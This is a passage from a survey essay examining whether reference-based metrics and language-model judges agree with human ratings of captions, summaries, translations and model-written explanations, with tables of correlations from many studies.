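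Vedantam and colleagues tested how often CIDEr matched people's choices between two captions. Crowd workers saw a reference and two candidates and picked the candidate more similar to the reference. The researchers repeated this with up to 48 references per photograph and took the candidate picked most often as the human choice. CIDEr matched that choice on 84% of pairs. In a separate test, people predicted the choice from half of the references and were right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for CIDEr.

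The average combines very different results on easy and hard pairs. CIDEr was right 99.7% of the time when one of the captions belonged to a different photograph, but 72% of the time when two machines had described the same photograph. BLEU-4 was right on 64% of those machine pairs. CIDEr looked excellent at comparing whole systems. The share of comparisons that each of the five captioning systems won according to CIDEr correlated at 0.98 with the share it won according to people. This is the averaging effect, although five systems are very few, and CIDEr and the raters still ordered two of them differently.

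In this design, the raters judged similarity to the references and never saw the photograph. The result therefore shows convergent validity for similarity to what people write, but not that CIDEr picks out captions that people find good or correct. On the Flickr8K expert ratings, where the raters did judge correctness, Vedantam and colleagues report a correlation of 0.58 for CIDEr and 0.56 for METEOR.

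Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning*, added a test that comes closer to measuring discriminant validity. They first computed text-level correlations on Flickr8K and on Composite, a set of 11,985 captions that crowd workers rated for correctness and thoroughness. Then they gave each metric 15,548 pairs of a correct caption and a distractor. Some distractors were the correct caption with the person or scene replaced at random, such as a man whose small boat is "on takeoff" instead of "on a lake". Others were captions of different photographs with a similar person or scene. Guessing would pick the correct caption in half of the pairs.

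| Metric | Correlation, Flickr8K | Correlation, Composite | Correct caption scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.64 | 0.42 | 65% |
| Word Mover's Distance | 0.60 | 0.43 | 83% |
| METEOR | 0.58 | 0.44 | 79% |
| CIDEr | 0.56 | 0.42 | 81% |
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.38 | 73% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.39 | 75% |

(Word Mover's Distance measures how far the word vectors of one text must move to match those of the other.) All of these correlations are low by Reiter's cut-offs. SPICE agreed best with the experts on Flickr8K but did worst on the distractors. When only the scene was wrong, it scored the correct caption higher just 54% of the time. Kilickaya and colleagues note that SPICE is very good at identifying irrelevant captions but has trouble telling bad ones from somewhat better ones. The correlation for such a metric will be inflated on a dataset with many irrelevant captions. Fine distinctions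 matter most for explanations, because a capable model rarely writes something unrelated to the question.

Kilickaya and colleagues recount that in a 2015 contest on COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, the best neural networks beat the human captions on the automatic metrics, but people who judged the captions still preferred the human ones. A likely reason is that each person notices something different, so one human caption only partly matches the others, while a network trained on thousands of captions learns to write the typical one. Similarity to human captions no longer showed whether a caption was as good as a human's. A model trained on human explanations could outscore its annotators in the same way.

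### Summaries

Summarization is the only field covered here in which researchers have compared overlap with what they call faithfulness, meaning support from the source document. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators check one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and mark whatever the article did not support. More than 70% of the machine-written summaries contained something unsupported.

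ROUGE and BERTScore, computed against the reference summaries, had correlations of about 0.2 or less with these judgments. A classifier that checked whether the article implied the summary had a correlation of roughly 0.43. That is still low, but the classifier did compare the summary with the article it was supposed to be faithful to.

The references were part of the problem. Each was the introductory sentence a journalist had written for the article, and about three quarters of them contained something the rest of the article didn't support, because the journalist knew things that weren't in the text. A summary could therefore score higher if it happened to include the same unsupported facts than if it kept to the article.

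### Translation since 2022

Translation researchers have tested metrics every year, and the results have shifted more than once. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) ranked 13 primary metrics that use references in that year's contest, across 201 combinations of language, kind of text and level. Metrics trained on human ratings, such as BLEURT and COMET, took the top places. BLEU came last, and the researchers use the paper's subtitle to urge readers to stop using it.

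Freitag and colleagues also changed the human ratings used to validate metrics. Professional translators and trained raters marked each error, and a typical major error counted five times as much as a minor one. In earlier contests, raters had given each translation a single overall score. Those scores ranked human translations below machine ones, but the expert ratings did not, and some metrics were already more reliable than the overall scores. A metric can therefore correlate poorly with human ratings because the ratings are unreliable.

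Trained metrics were still ahead in 2024. Then, in 2025, the overlap metrics came back. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared metrics on 14 language pairs with references. At the system level they measured how often a metric and the raters agreed on which of two systems was better, with partial credit where the difference was uncertain. At the text level they did the same for two translations of one passage. These are accuracies, so Reiter's cut-offs for correlations don't apply to them. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces results from the 2026 contest, which used a correlation at the text level:

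| Metric | Uses a reference | 2025, systems | 2025, texts | 2026, systems | 2026, texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (overlap of character sequences) | yes | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on parts of words) | yes | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| COMET-22 (trained on ratings) | yes | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | 0.85 | 0.49 | | |
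| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | no | | | 0.92 | 0.74 |

Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the overlap metrics in 2025 surprising and don't claim to have fully explained it. Part of the explanation is that the test passages were longer and harder than before and covered more languages. Another part is that some developers had trained their translation systems to score well on metrics like COMET. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have been trained this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.71 to 0.77 at the system level, matching BLEU. A metric can thus lose validity because people optimise for it, even if its formula stays the same. This would also apply to a score for explanations.

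*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) gives similar evidence for whole documents. It compares how metrics and people rank nine systems, which form 36 pairs. Under one of two test conditions, chrF and BLEU each agreed with people on 30 pairs, and the trained metric xCOMET agreed on 27. Under the other condition, the counts were 34 and 29.

By 2026, language-model judges led at both levels, and the best ones worked without references. So the advice to drop BLEU held up in one sense, but the trained metrics that replaced it no longer lead.

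Metrics still do poorly on single texts. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that three trained metrics agreed with human preferences between translations from the 2025 contest only 56% to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. People do not agree with each other much better. In *Hy-MT3*, ten English majors scored 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of nearly 16 points. A single annotator picked the same winner as the experts' consensus in 55% of pairs, even though that consensus started from the annotators' own scores.

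In one of two further checks relevant to explanations, Lavie and colleagues included a scorer that is given only the translation, without the source or a reference, so it cannot assess whether the meaning is right. Its text-level accuracy was 0.49, the same as GPT-4.1's and not far below BLEU's 0.54. Evidently, a metric can agree with raters quite a lot based only on how the text reads. Without such a baseline, readers could easily take this agreement as evidence that a metric measures meaning.

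The other check found that metrics that rely on a reference are less accurate when the reference is worse. Raters ranked the reference translation above every machine translation in five language pairs, but in the middle in three others. BLEU's system-level accuracy was 0.15 lower in the second group than in the first, and BERTScore's fell by about the same amount. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, which did not use the reference, fell by 0.03.

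Small differences in score are also weak evidence of a difference in quality. Lavie and colleagues estimate that two translation systems must differ by 3 BLEU points before one can be 80% confident that human raters would also find a significant difference in the same direction. Wu and colleagues report a gain of about 2 points on e-SNLI, which is below that threshold, though the threshold for explanations may be different.

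### What the raters could see

In all of these fields, the evidence needed to judge a text was available. Someone who knows both languages can compare a translation with its source, and anyone can compare a caption with its photograph or a summary with its article. This is probably also why language-model judges can now evaluate translations without references. A reference saves the judge from reading the source, so a judge that reads the source well needs it less.

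The premise and the hypothesis give a careful rater enough information to prefer sentence A to sentence C. Judging whether a self-explanation is faithful also requires knowing what happened inside the model, which the rater cannot see. Even a metric that agreed perfectly with such raters therefore could not tell a faithful A from an unfaithful one.

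## Do the scores agree with human ratings of explanations?

In November 2026, researchers were still using similarity to human explanations as a sign of plausibility. Sun, for example, uses SacreBLEU and BERTScore this way to score explanations of e-SNLI labels. Only a few studies have collected both similarity scores and human ratings, which we need to find out whether this practice is justified. Their results depend heavily on the dataset and on whether they compare whole systems or single explanations.

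### Comparing systems

Doubts about BLEU began with the e-SNLI paper. Camburu and colleagues scored the third human explanation of each test pair against the first two and got a BLEU of 22.51. Their answer-first network scored nearly the same, 22.40, against the same two references, although only 35% of its explanations had passed their hand grading. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on hand grading from then on.

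Their full results are a little kinder to BLEU:

| Source of the explanations | BLEU | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first network | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Human annotators | 22.51 | about 90% |
| Explanation-first network | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Explanation-first network that can look back at the input | 27.58 | 64.27% |

Among the three networks, BLEU rises with correctness. This is weak evidence, since two unrelated rankings of three systems will agree one time in six. The hand grading also covered only the first 100 test pairs (80 for the answer-first network, because it got the other labels wrong). But it does suggest that BLEU can rank similar systems trained on the same data. It fails badly on the human annotators, who come out below two networks that were wrong a third to a half of the time. (The 90% for humans comes from a separate sample of 1,000 explanations.)

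Narang and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether an explanation supports its label, using 100 examples per dataset and five workers per example. On e-SNLI, the workers accepted 90% of WT5-11B's explanations but only 78% of the human references. A system that copied the references word for word would have had a perfect BLEU score but a lower human rating than WT5-11B.

The references were much worse in CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for commonsense questions. For a question about what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer" and the reference explanation is "health complications". Workers accepted 16% of the references and 30% of WT5-11B's explanations. A sensible explanation can resemble a nonsensical reference only by accident, and the explanations Narang and colleagues wrote themselves got a BLEU score of 0.51 out of 100, while WT5-11B's got 5.17.

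Schuff and colleagues ran a larger user study. They compared seven systems, with BLEU scores from 18.84 to 29.01, and the human references on 100 sentence pairs, half of which required a lot of outside knowledge. They collected five ratings for each pair in each of the eight conditions. Crowd workers judged whether the label was correct and whether the explanation was correct, was grammatical, and included the commonsense knowledge needed. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient workers were and how difficult pairs were.

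The systems with the highest and lowest BLEU scores, more than 10 points apart, did not differ significantly on any of the four questions. The human references ranked in the lower half on all four. Schuff and colleagues call this an "alarming disconnect" between automatic scores and human ratings.

That is somewhat too strong. Two pairs of systems did differ significantly in how often workers called their explanations correct, and in both pairs the system with the higher BLEU did better. An ensemble with a BLEU of 27.09 beat two systems with scores just under 20. The study also couldn't detect small differences. With 500 yes-or-no ratings per condition and 28 pairs of conditions to compare, a difference would have to be roughly ten percentage points to be significant. The number of usable ratings was probably lower, because Schuff and colleagues discarded the 31% of responses that took less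 than five minutes. So a gain of ten BLEU points may well make explanations slightly better, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) shows a clearer failure. It compares explanations from systems that answer questions about images, under a color and a greyscale condition. Users' ratings for the two conditions were at opposite ends of the scale, but the BERTScores were nearly the same. The BERTScores did match users' ratings on which of two datasets had the better explanations.

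### Scoring single explanations

Two studies from 2021 measured text-level correlations, and they were very different in design.

Clinciu and colleagues asked 85 people to explain three diagrams of Bayesian networks, which show how some events make others more or less likely. In one diagram, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other people then rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The highest-rated explanations became the references.

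*e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) collected human ratings of 3,566 explanations that models wrote for their own answers. The explanations came from four models and three datasets: VQA-X, VCR, and e-SNLI-VE, a version of e-SNLI in which a photograph replaces the premise. For each explanation, three crowd workers first answered the question themselves, then said whether the explanation justified the answer. They could choose "yes" (scored as 1), "weak yes" (2/3), "weak no" (1/3) or "no" (0).

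The table gives rank correlations between each metric and the ratings:

| Metric | Diagrams, informativeness | Diagrams, clarity | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | All of e-ViL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 | 0.216 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 | 0.238 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.288 |
| CIDEr | | | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 | 0.245 |
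| SPICE | | | 0.407 | 0.162 | 0.116 | 0.235 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 | 0.293 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 | 0.248 |

All of these are far below 0.70, where Reiter's "medium" category starts. BERTScore's 0.293 is the best result across the whole of e-ViL, and even that may overstate its agreement with human ratings, since its average over the three separate datasets is 0.25. Pooling the datasets probably raises the correlation for a metric that gives higher scores to VQA-X explanations, which are better on the whole, even if the metric can't tell which of two VQA-X explanations is better.

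The best metric also varied between datasets. BLEURT did best on the diagrams but was the worst of these seven on VQA-X, where METEOR, the worst on informativeness, did best. Even within the diagram study, BLEURT's correlation with informativeness ranged from 0.25 on one diagram to 0.58 on another.

Overlap metrics can score a bad explanation above a good one, as happened with two explanations of the same diagram. The diagram shows how a harvest and a subsidy affect a product's cost, and how the cost affects whether people buy it. One explanation states that harvest and subsidies dictate the cost and that buying depends on the cost, with an example of each in brackets. It got the top rating of 7 for both informativeness and clarity. The other, "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??", got 2 and 1.5. BLEU-1, ROUGE-1 and METEOR all scored the bad explanation higher.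 BERTScore gave both 0.20. BLEU-2 and ROUGE-2 scored the good one higher, but only by 0.09 to 0, while BLEURT scored it higher by 0.51 to 0.30.

Some features of the diagram study probably make the metrics look better than they are. Clinciu and colleagues removed explanations that raters disagreed about, which left 142 relatively clear cases. They also picked the references using the same ratings that they then tried to predict. Informativeness and clarity correlated at 0.82 with each other, so the study can't show that any metric measures one rather than the other. People wrote all the texts, which were about diagrams anyone could see, so there was no model whose answer needed explaining.

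### How much is the raters' fault?

Inconsistent raters lower the correlation between human ratings and any metric, even a perfect one. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) first tried to collect ratings of explanations from crowd workers for *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*. The workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.139. They then hired and trained graduate students, whose agreement was 0.721.

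If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3α/(1 + 2α). We can't expect any metric's correlation with that average to exceed the square root of that reliability. This limit is 0.57 for the untrained crowd workers and about 0.80 for Clinciu and colleagues' raters, whose alpha for informativeness was 0.377.

So noisy ratings don't explain why BLEURT only reached 0.39 on the diagrams. Noise might explain more in e-ViL, which also used crowd workers. If those workers were as inconsistent as the ones Huang and colleagues gave up on, METEOR's 0.438 on VQA-X would be fairly close to the highest correlation that such noisy ratings would allow. They were probably more consistent, since Kayser and colleagues threw out the ratings of anyone who got the question itself wrong.

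### One reference, many good explanations

For most metrics, the correlation on VCR is less than a third of the correlation on VQA-X. CIDEr falls from 0.404 to 0.093. Kayser and colleagues suggest that VCR explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same answer. One VCR question asks what would happen if one character gave another a bottle of wine. The reference says the recipient would get drunk because he is sad and sad people drink too much. Someone else might have said that he already looks drunk or is alone at the table.

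Even short questions can have this problem. If the question is whether a girl is happy, both her big smile and her team's goal are good explanations for "yes". The two explanations share almost no words and have different meanings, so better recognition of paraphrases doesn't help.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a question has *k* good explanations, all equally common, and that the reference gives one of them. The metric is perfect at detecting whether a candidate gives the same explanation as the reference, and scores it 1 if so and 0 if not. If a share *v* of the candidates are good, the correlation between the metric and actual quality is

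$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{k-v}}$$

| Good explanations per question | Half of candidates good | 90% of candidates good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

With five good explanations per question, this otherwise perfect metric does no better than the real metrics did. The right-hand column is more worrying for current models because, as explanations improve, a larger share of the low scores goes to good explanations that differ from the reference.

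Models may already have passed that point on some tasks. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations by small Llama models. The average was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for versions with further training. Nearly every explanation got the top mark, so the ratings had very little variation for a metric to predict.

More references would help. If five explanations are equally common, having three independent references instead of one raises the chance that at least one matches a good candidate from 20% to 49%. In the model above, with half of the candidates good, the correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.57. But most datasets don't have three references. *DesignQA* (2024), a benchmark about engineering documents, has one per explanation. Its BLEU-4 scores were always near zero, so it switched to BLEU-2, which produces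 higher scores but doesn't help when an explanation gives a different reason from the reference.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object on principle to using a single reference explanation. Their example is hate speech, where annotators with different backgrounds may read the same post differently and so give it different labels and explanations. If one annotator's explanation is the standard, the evaluation counts a model's agreement with another annotator as an error. They want evaluations to allow several valid explanations and experts in the field to check the metrics.

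They also point out that plausibility depends on who is reading. A patient may be convinced by a diagnosis full of technical terms, while a doctor spots the faulty reasoning. If so, there isn't a single human rating for a metric to agree with. Their paper is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how much a single reference distorts scores, but the drop from VQA-X to VCR is what one would expect if they are right. A drawback of their proposal is that someone has to decide which explanations are valid, which takes the kind of human judgment that automatic scores were supposed to replace.

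### Wrong answers

Kayser and colleagues collected ratings only for questions the model had answered correctly, and assumed that any explanation of a wrong answer is also wrong. This restriction makes practical sense because a reference that explains why the answer is "yes" can't be used to judge an explanation of "no".

Explanations of wrong answers are often the ones people most need to judge. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. A study limited to correct answers can't show whether a metric would detect such explanations.

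It also can't show how an explanation that reveals a mistake would score. Camburu and colleagues describe a pair whose premise says that people are facing the camera and whose hypothesis says that they are posing for a picture. The correct label is entailment, but their answer-first network overlooked the camera and chose "neutral". They note that its explanation was otherwise correct and supported the wrong label. That explanation could have helped someone find out what went wrong, although it would not have resembled the references.

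Including wrong answers might well have raised the correlations in e-ViL, because many explanations for those answers would have had both low ratings and low similarity to the reference. But much of that agreement would have come from the answers being wrong, and it is easier to check directly whether an answer is correct.

### Learned metrics and language-model judges

One alternative is to train a metric on ratings of explanations instead of ratings of translations. In *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-Checking Explanations with Transformers*, Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers rate 2,621 machine-written explanations of why a claim is true or false, then trained language models to predict the ratings.

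The best model was good at predicting whether workers would say that an explanation contradicted the source article. On such factual questions, its correlation with the ratings reached about 0.7. It was only slightly better than the baseline at predicting whether workers would find the explanation convincing, the question closest to plausibility. The workers themselves were unanimous about convincingness for only 17% of explanations. Feher and colleagues also used ChatGPT to settle ties on the factual questions but not on convincingness, so some of the factual labels came from a language model.

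Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for ratings directly, without any training. They used 300 explanations from e-SNLI and from datasets on political fact-checking and implicit hate speech. The prompt contained the original text, its label, the explanation and some examples of good and bad explanations, but no reference explanation for the item. This avoids the single-reference problem because GPT-3.5 can give high ratings to explanations that offer different reasons.

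Across datasets and criteria, GPT-3.5's ratings had linear correlations of 0.636 to 0.888 with those of the trained students. These aren't strictly comparable with the rank correlations above, but the rank correlations between GPT-3.5's and the students' ratings were also high, at 0.502 to 0.849. GPT-3.5's ratings cost $2, compared with $450 for the students'.

However, people had written all of these explanations. The judge also did worse when it had to make finer distinctions. On e-SNLI, its F1 for informativeness was 0.88 with two grades (low and high) but 0.64 with three. On the hate speech explanations, its two-grade F1 for informativeness was 0.97, only slightly above the baseline of 0.96.

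Results for explanations written by models are much less encouraging. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, had people with advanced degrees in medicine or healthcare rate GPT-4's explanations of 30 exam questions. They compared the ratings with similarity to expert-written references and with G-Eval, a method that gets grades from a language model:

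| Metric | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, coherence | 0.32 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| G-Eval, consistency | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.17 |
| BLEURT | 0.16 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.01 | −0.28 | −0.05 |
| BERTScore | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.14 |

With only 30 explanations, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.36 to be significant, so none of these is distinguishable from zero. The negative correlations are therefore not proof that the metrics score incomplete explanations higher. When Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4 with PaLM 2 as whole systems, the raters preferred GPT-4 on all three criteria, and most of the metrics also scored it higher.

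Newer judges have had mixed results as well. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) examines self-explanations by compressed models, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B as judges. On trustworthiness, the scores from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had a correlation of 0.862 with each other and almost none with those from Gemma3-27B. No judge's scores correlated significantly with the human ratings in the user study. But the best correlations were about 0.5, and their p-values imply that each was computed from only about 12 data points, which is too few to tell a fairly good judge from a useless one.

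Agreement among language-model judges can be misleading too. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three such judges with three human annotators on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models' judgments were consistent, but they followed a pattern the models shared rather than the human consensus.

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged passages that were supposed to explain predicted outcomes of cases at the same court. Over 30 documents, the models' agreement with a legal expert was fair at best, and they often disagreed with each other about the same document. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), which used a simple flower-classification task, also concludes that such judges can't yet replace people.

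Most of these judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, and language-model judges of translation have improved quickly, so better judges of explanations may already exist. Showing this would require testing newer models on several hundred model-written explanations of varying quality that trained people have rated.

### What question did the raters answer?

The main studies differ in who wrote the explanations and in what people judged:

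| Study | Source of the explanations | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues | Networks explaining their own labels | Whether the explanation gives the correct reasons for the label |
| Clinciu and colleagues | People explaining diagrams | How relevant and how clear it is |
| Kayser and colleagues | Models explaining their own answers | Whether it justifies the answer |
| Schuff and colleagues | Models explaining their own labels, and human references | Whether it is correct, grammatical and includes the needed knowledge |
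| Huang and colleagues | People | How informative and how clear it is |
| Chen and colleagues | Models explaining a correct answer given to them | Whether it is complete, correct and relevant |

In half of these studies, the explanation was not a model's account of its own answer. The other studies did use such accounts but didn't ask raters whether the explanation stated the model's actual reason. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* told annotators to ignore the model's internal reasoning. Kayser and colleagues leave faithfulness to future work, and Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their model could be making up a plausible explanation.

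The correlations are therefore evidence only about plausibility. For single explanations, that evidence is weak, with agreement ranging from moderate on VQA-X to almost none on VCR.

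## Do the scores reward style or content?

Some of the agreement between metrics and raters may come from style alone. Much of the evidence supports the claim that reference scores reward models for mimicking how annotators write. It does not support the common charge that the scores reward only mimicry, so that a model that writes like the annotators will score well whatever reasons it gives.

### What a candidate can share with its reference

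A candidate can match its reference in phrasing, in topic words, in the label it implies, or in the reason it gives. Suppose the premise is "A woman plays guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "The woman is famous", so the correct label is neutral. An annotator writes "just because a woman plays guitar doesn't mean she is famous". Here are three invented candidates:

| Candidate | What it shares with the reference | ROUGE-1 |
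|---|---|---|
| "just because a man drives fast doesn't mean he is late" | Phrasing and implied label | 0.55 |
| "a famous woman plays guitar" | Topic words | 0.45 |
| "many guitarists on stage are unknown" | Implied label and reason | 0 |

The last candidate is the only usable explanation, and the first is about a different pair of sentences altogether.

Other metrics reward different parts of an explanation. If annotators use "just because" and "doesn't mean" throughout the dataset, CIDEr mostly compares topic words. SPICE captures the topic and some of the content. BERTScore can match "guitarists" with "guitar" and probably "unknown" with "famous", but the last two are opposites, so that match also reflects topic. Of the metrics here, only BLEURT and language-model judges could learn to recognise the reason itself, though they are not guaranteed to do so.

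*Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020) measures how much each kind of word match contributes to a summary's score. This is possible for ROUGE-1 and BERTScore because both work by pairing words. On summaries from a 2008 contest, topic words accounted for about 70% of the ROUGE-1 score and function words such as "the" for 55% (the categories overlap). Only 2% came from cases where a verb and its subject or object both matched, which is roughly what it takes for two texts to report the same event. For BERTScore, the figures were 58%, 32% and 1%.

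That last category is strict, since ROUGE gives no credit for a paraphrase with a different verb. Deutsch and Roth also used summaries in which experts marked all phrases that expressed the same piece of information. By this looser standard, shared information accounted for 25% of ROUGE-1 and 15% of BERTScore.

A small share of the score can still determine a ranking. If all systems match about the same number of function words, those matches raise every score by about the same amount, and the order depends on the remaining matches. When Deutsch and Roth compared an older summarizer with a newer one, the newer one scored 7% higher on ROUGE-1 but 22% higher on matching subject, verb and object together. ROUGE ranked the two systems correctly but understated the improvement in content.

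### Templates

Much of the phrasing in e-SNLI is predictable. Camburu and colleagues found the 11% of explanations that they sent back as empty by flagging any within a few character edits of a template on their list. Wiegreffe and Marasović count 56 templates on that list. They also cite later work that found even the corrected explanations largely follow 28 templates, each tied to one label, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment.

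Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that such templates aren't always bad. "X is another form of Y" may be the right explanation if X and Y are the right words. In that case all the content is in X and Y, but BLEU gives the words in between just as much weight.

The templates differ by label, so an explanation usually reveals its label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the human explanation alone, and it was right 97% of the time. A system that predicts labels more accurately will therefore use the matching stock phrases more often, and its explanations can get a higher BLEU score even if its reasons are no better.

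One of Camburu and colleagues' test pairs shows how far a score can depart from correctness. The premise is that three firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside it. One network's explanation began "The fact that three firemen are putting out of a subway station" and ended by saying that this doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. Camburu and colleagues gave it a grade of 0, although changing one of its roughly twenty words, the first "putting", to "coming" would make it correct.

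If the corrected sentence were the reference, the faulty one would get a BLEU-4 of 0.87. Another network wrote that the firefighters "may not be putting out a fire inside of the subway station", which would get only 0.14, although Camburu and colleagues graded it as fully correct. This choice of reference favours the faulty sentence, but "the fact that ... does not imply ..." is one of the templates on their list, so an annotator could easily have written the corrected sentence.

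In CoS-E, 529 questions have the same reference explanation, "rivers flow trough valleys". Wiegreffe and Marasović think a single worker probably wrote them all. A model that repeated this sentence, including the spelling mistake, would get a perfect score on all 529 questions. If it spelled "through" correctly, its BLEU-4 would be zero.

### Explanations that ignore the input

A model can guess some reference explanations from the answer alone. *e-ViL* points out that this is true of many explanations in VQA-X. In one example, the question is what the woman in a photograph is doing, the answer is "surfing", and the explanation is that she is riding a wave on a surfboard. This predictability may be part of the reason metrics agreed with raters better on VQA-X than on the other datasets.

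People can also give good ratings to explanations that make little use of the image. RVT, one of the four models in *e-ViL*, uses the language model GPT-2 to write explanations, and RVT's only information about the image is a list of detected objects. On average, raters gave its explanations 62.8 out of 100, compared with 59.2 and 60.1 for two models that worked from features of the image itself. *e-ViL* attributes this to GPT-2's ability to write convincing explanations without much reference to the image.

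The raters also rewarded content, although good writing could partly make up for weak content. They marked 20% of RVT's explanations as untrue to the image, slightly less than for the two lower-rated models (25% and 22%). A fourth model also used GPT-2 but gave it much more information about the image. Its average rating was 68.5, and raters marked only 16% of its explanations as untrue.

Guessing works much less well on e-SNLI, as we saw in the results from the network without the premise. How well a model can score while ignoring its input depends on the dataset.

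### Grammar and sufficiency

*Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examines more directly which qualities the metrics track. Crowd workers rated explanations from 1 to 3 on several criteria, including grammar, sufficiency (whether the explanation shows why this answer fits this question) and conciseness. The paper then compares the ratings of explanations with low and high metric scores on ECQA, a dataset of commonsense questions. It reports that BLEU and BERTScore were consistent with the ratings for grammar but clearly inconsistent with those for sufficiency and conciseness. BLEU matched the ratings less well than BERTScore, and many explanations with low BLEU scores got good ratings.

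This directly supports the charge, but Li and colleagues' averages for whole systems are less clear. The base system in this table is OPT-13B, a language model that explains answers without training on ECQA. "Filtered" means a second model chose the best of eight attempts, and "rewritten" means Li and colleagues' method then edited the text.

| System | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | BERTScore | Grammar | Sufficiency | Conciseness |
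|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on ECQA explanations | 11.22 | 78.25 | 87.67 | 2.94 | 2.40 | 1.84 |
| OPT, filtered and rewritten | 3.19 | 20.51 | 85.86 | 2.93 | 2.35 | 2.56 |
| OPT, filtered | 3.39 | 17.10 | 85.35 | 2.90 | 2.30 | 1.77 |
| OPT, rewritten | 2.78 | 16.76 | 85.02 | 2.97 | 2.17 | 2.59 |
| OPT, shortened by extracting phrases | 3.78 | 16.82 | 84.75 | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.75 |
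| OPT | 3.15 | 14.48 | 84.38 | 2.88 | 2.02 | 1.73 |

BERTScore ranks the six systems in almost the same order as sufficiency does, with only the last two swapped. Its ranking matches the one for grammar less well. BLEU ranks the system with the worst grammar and the worst sufficiency second. Six systems are too few to prove much, but the study doesn't show that BERTScore measures only grammar. All but one of the systems had nearly perfect grammar, which makes grammar a poor test of any metric.

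The first two rows are the best evidence in the study that scores reward style. The trained GPT-2 has more than three times the BLEU and CIDEr of the system below it, yet its explanations are barely more sufficient and much less concise. It was the only system trained on explanations from the dataset, so it had learned how these annotators write. It also had the highest scores on e-SNLI, which Li and colleagues suspect is due to stock phrases such as "a paraphrase of". BLEU therefore puts a model that has never seen a dataset's explanations at an unfair disadvantage against one trained on them.

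When neither system has had that training, the scores can reflect content. *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a language model explain what is wrong with statements such as "John put an elephant into the fridge". In the basic version, the model received only the statement. In the other, it first wrote sensible variants, such as John putting a turkey into the fridge, and then used them to work out what was wrong.

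The variants raised BLEU from 1.88 to 3.39 and BERTScore from 48.7 to 51.5. Annotators also judged which explanation in each of 100 pairs stated the actual conflict, for example that an elephant is bigger than a fridge. They chose the version with variants in 35% of their judgments and the basic version in 19%, with ties in the rest. The results on e-SNLI were similar. Both versions used the same model, OPT-175B, and neither had reference explanations to imitate, so a difference in learned style is unlikely to explain the higher scores. Even BLEU, which Cheng and colleagues consider too harsh for explanations, was higher for the version with better content.

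### Copying a stronger model

References can also come from another model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models, including LLaMA, on large numbers of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

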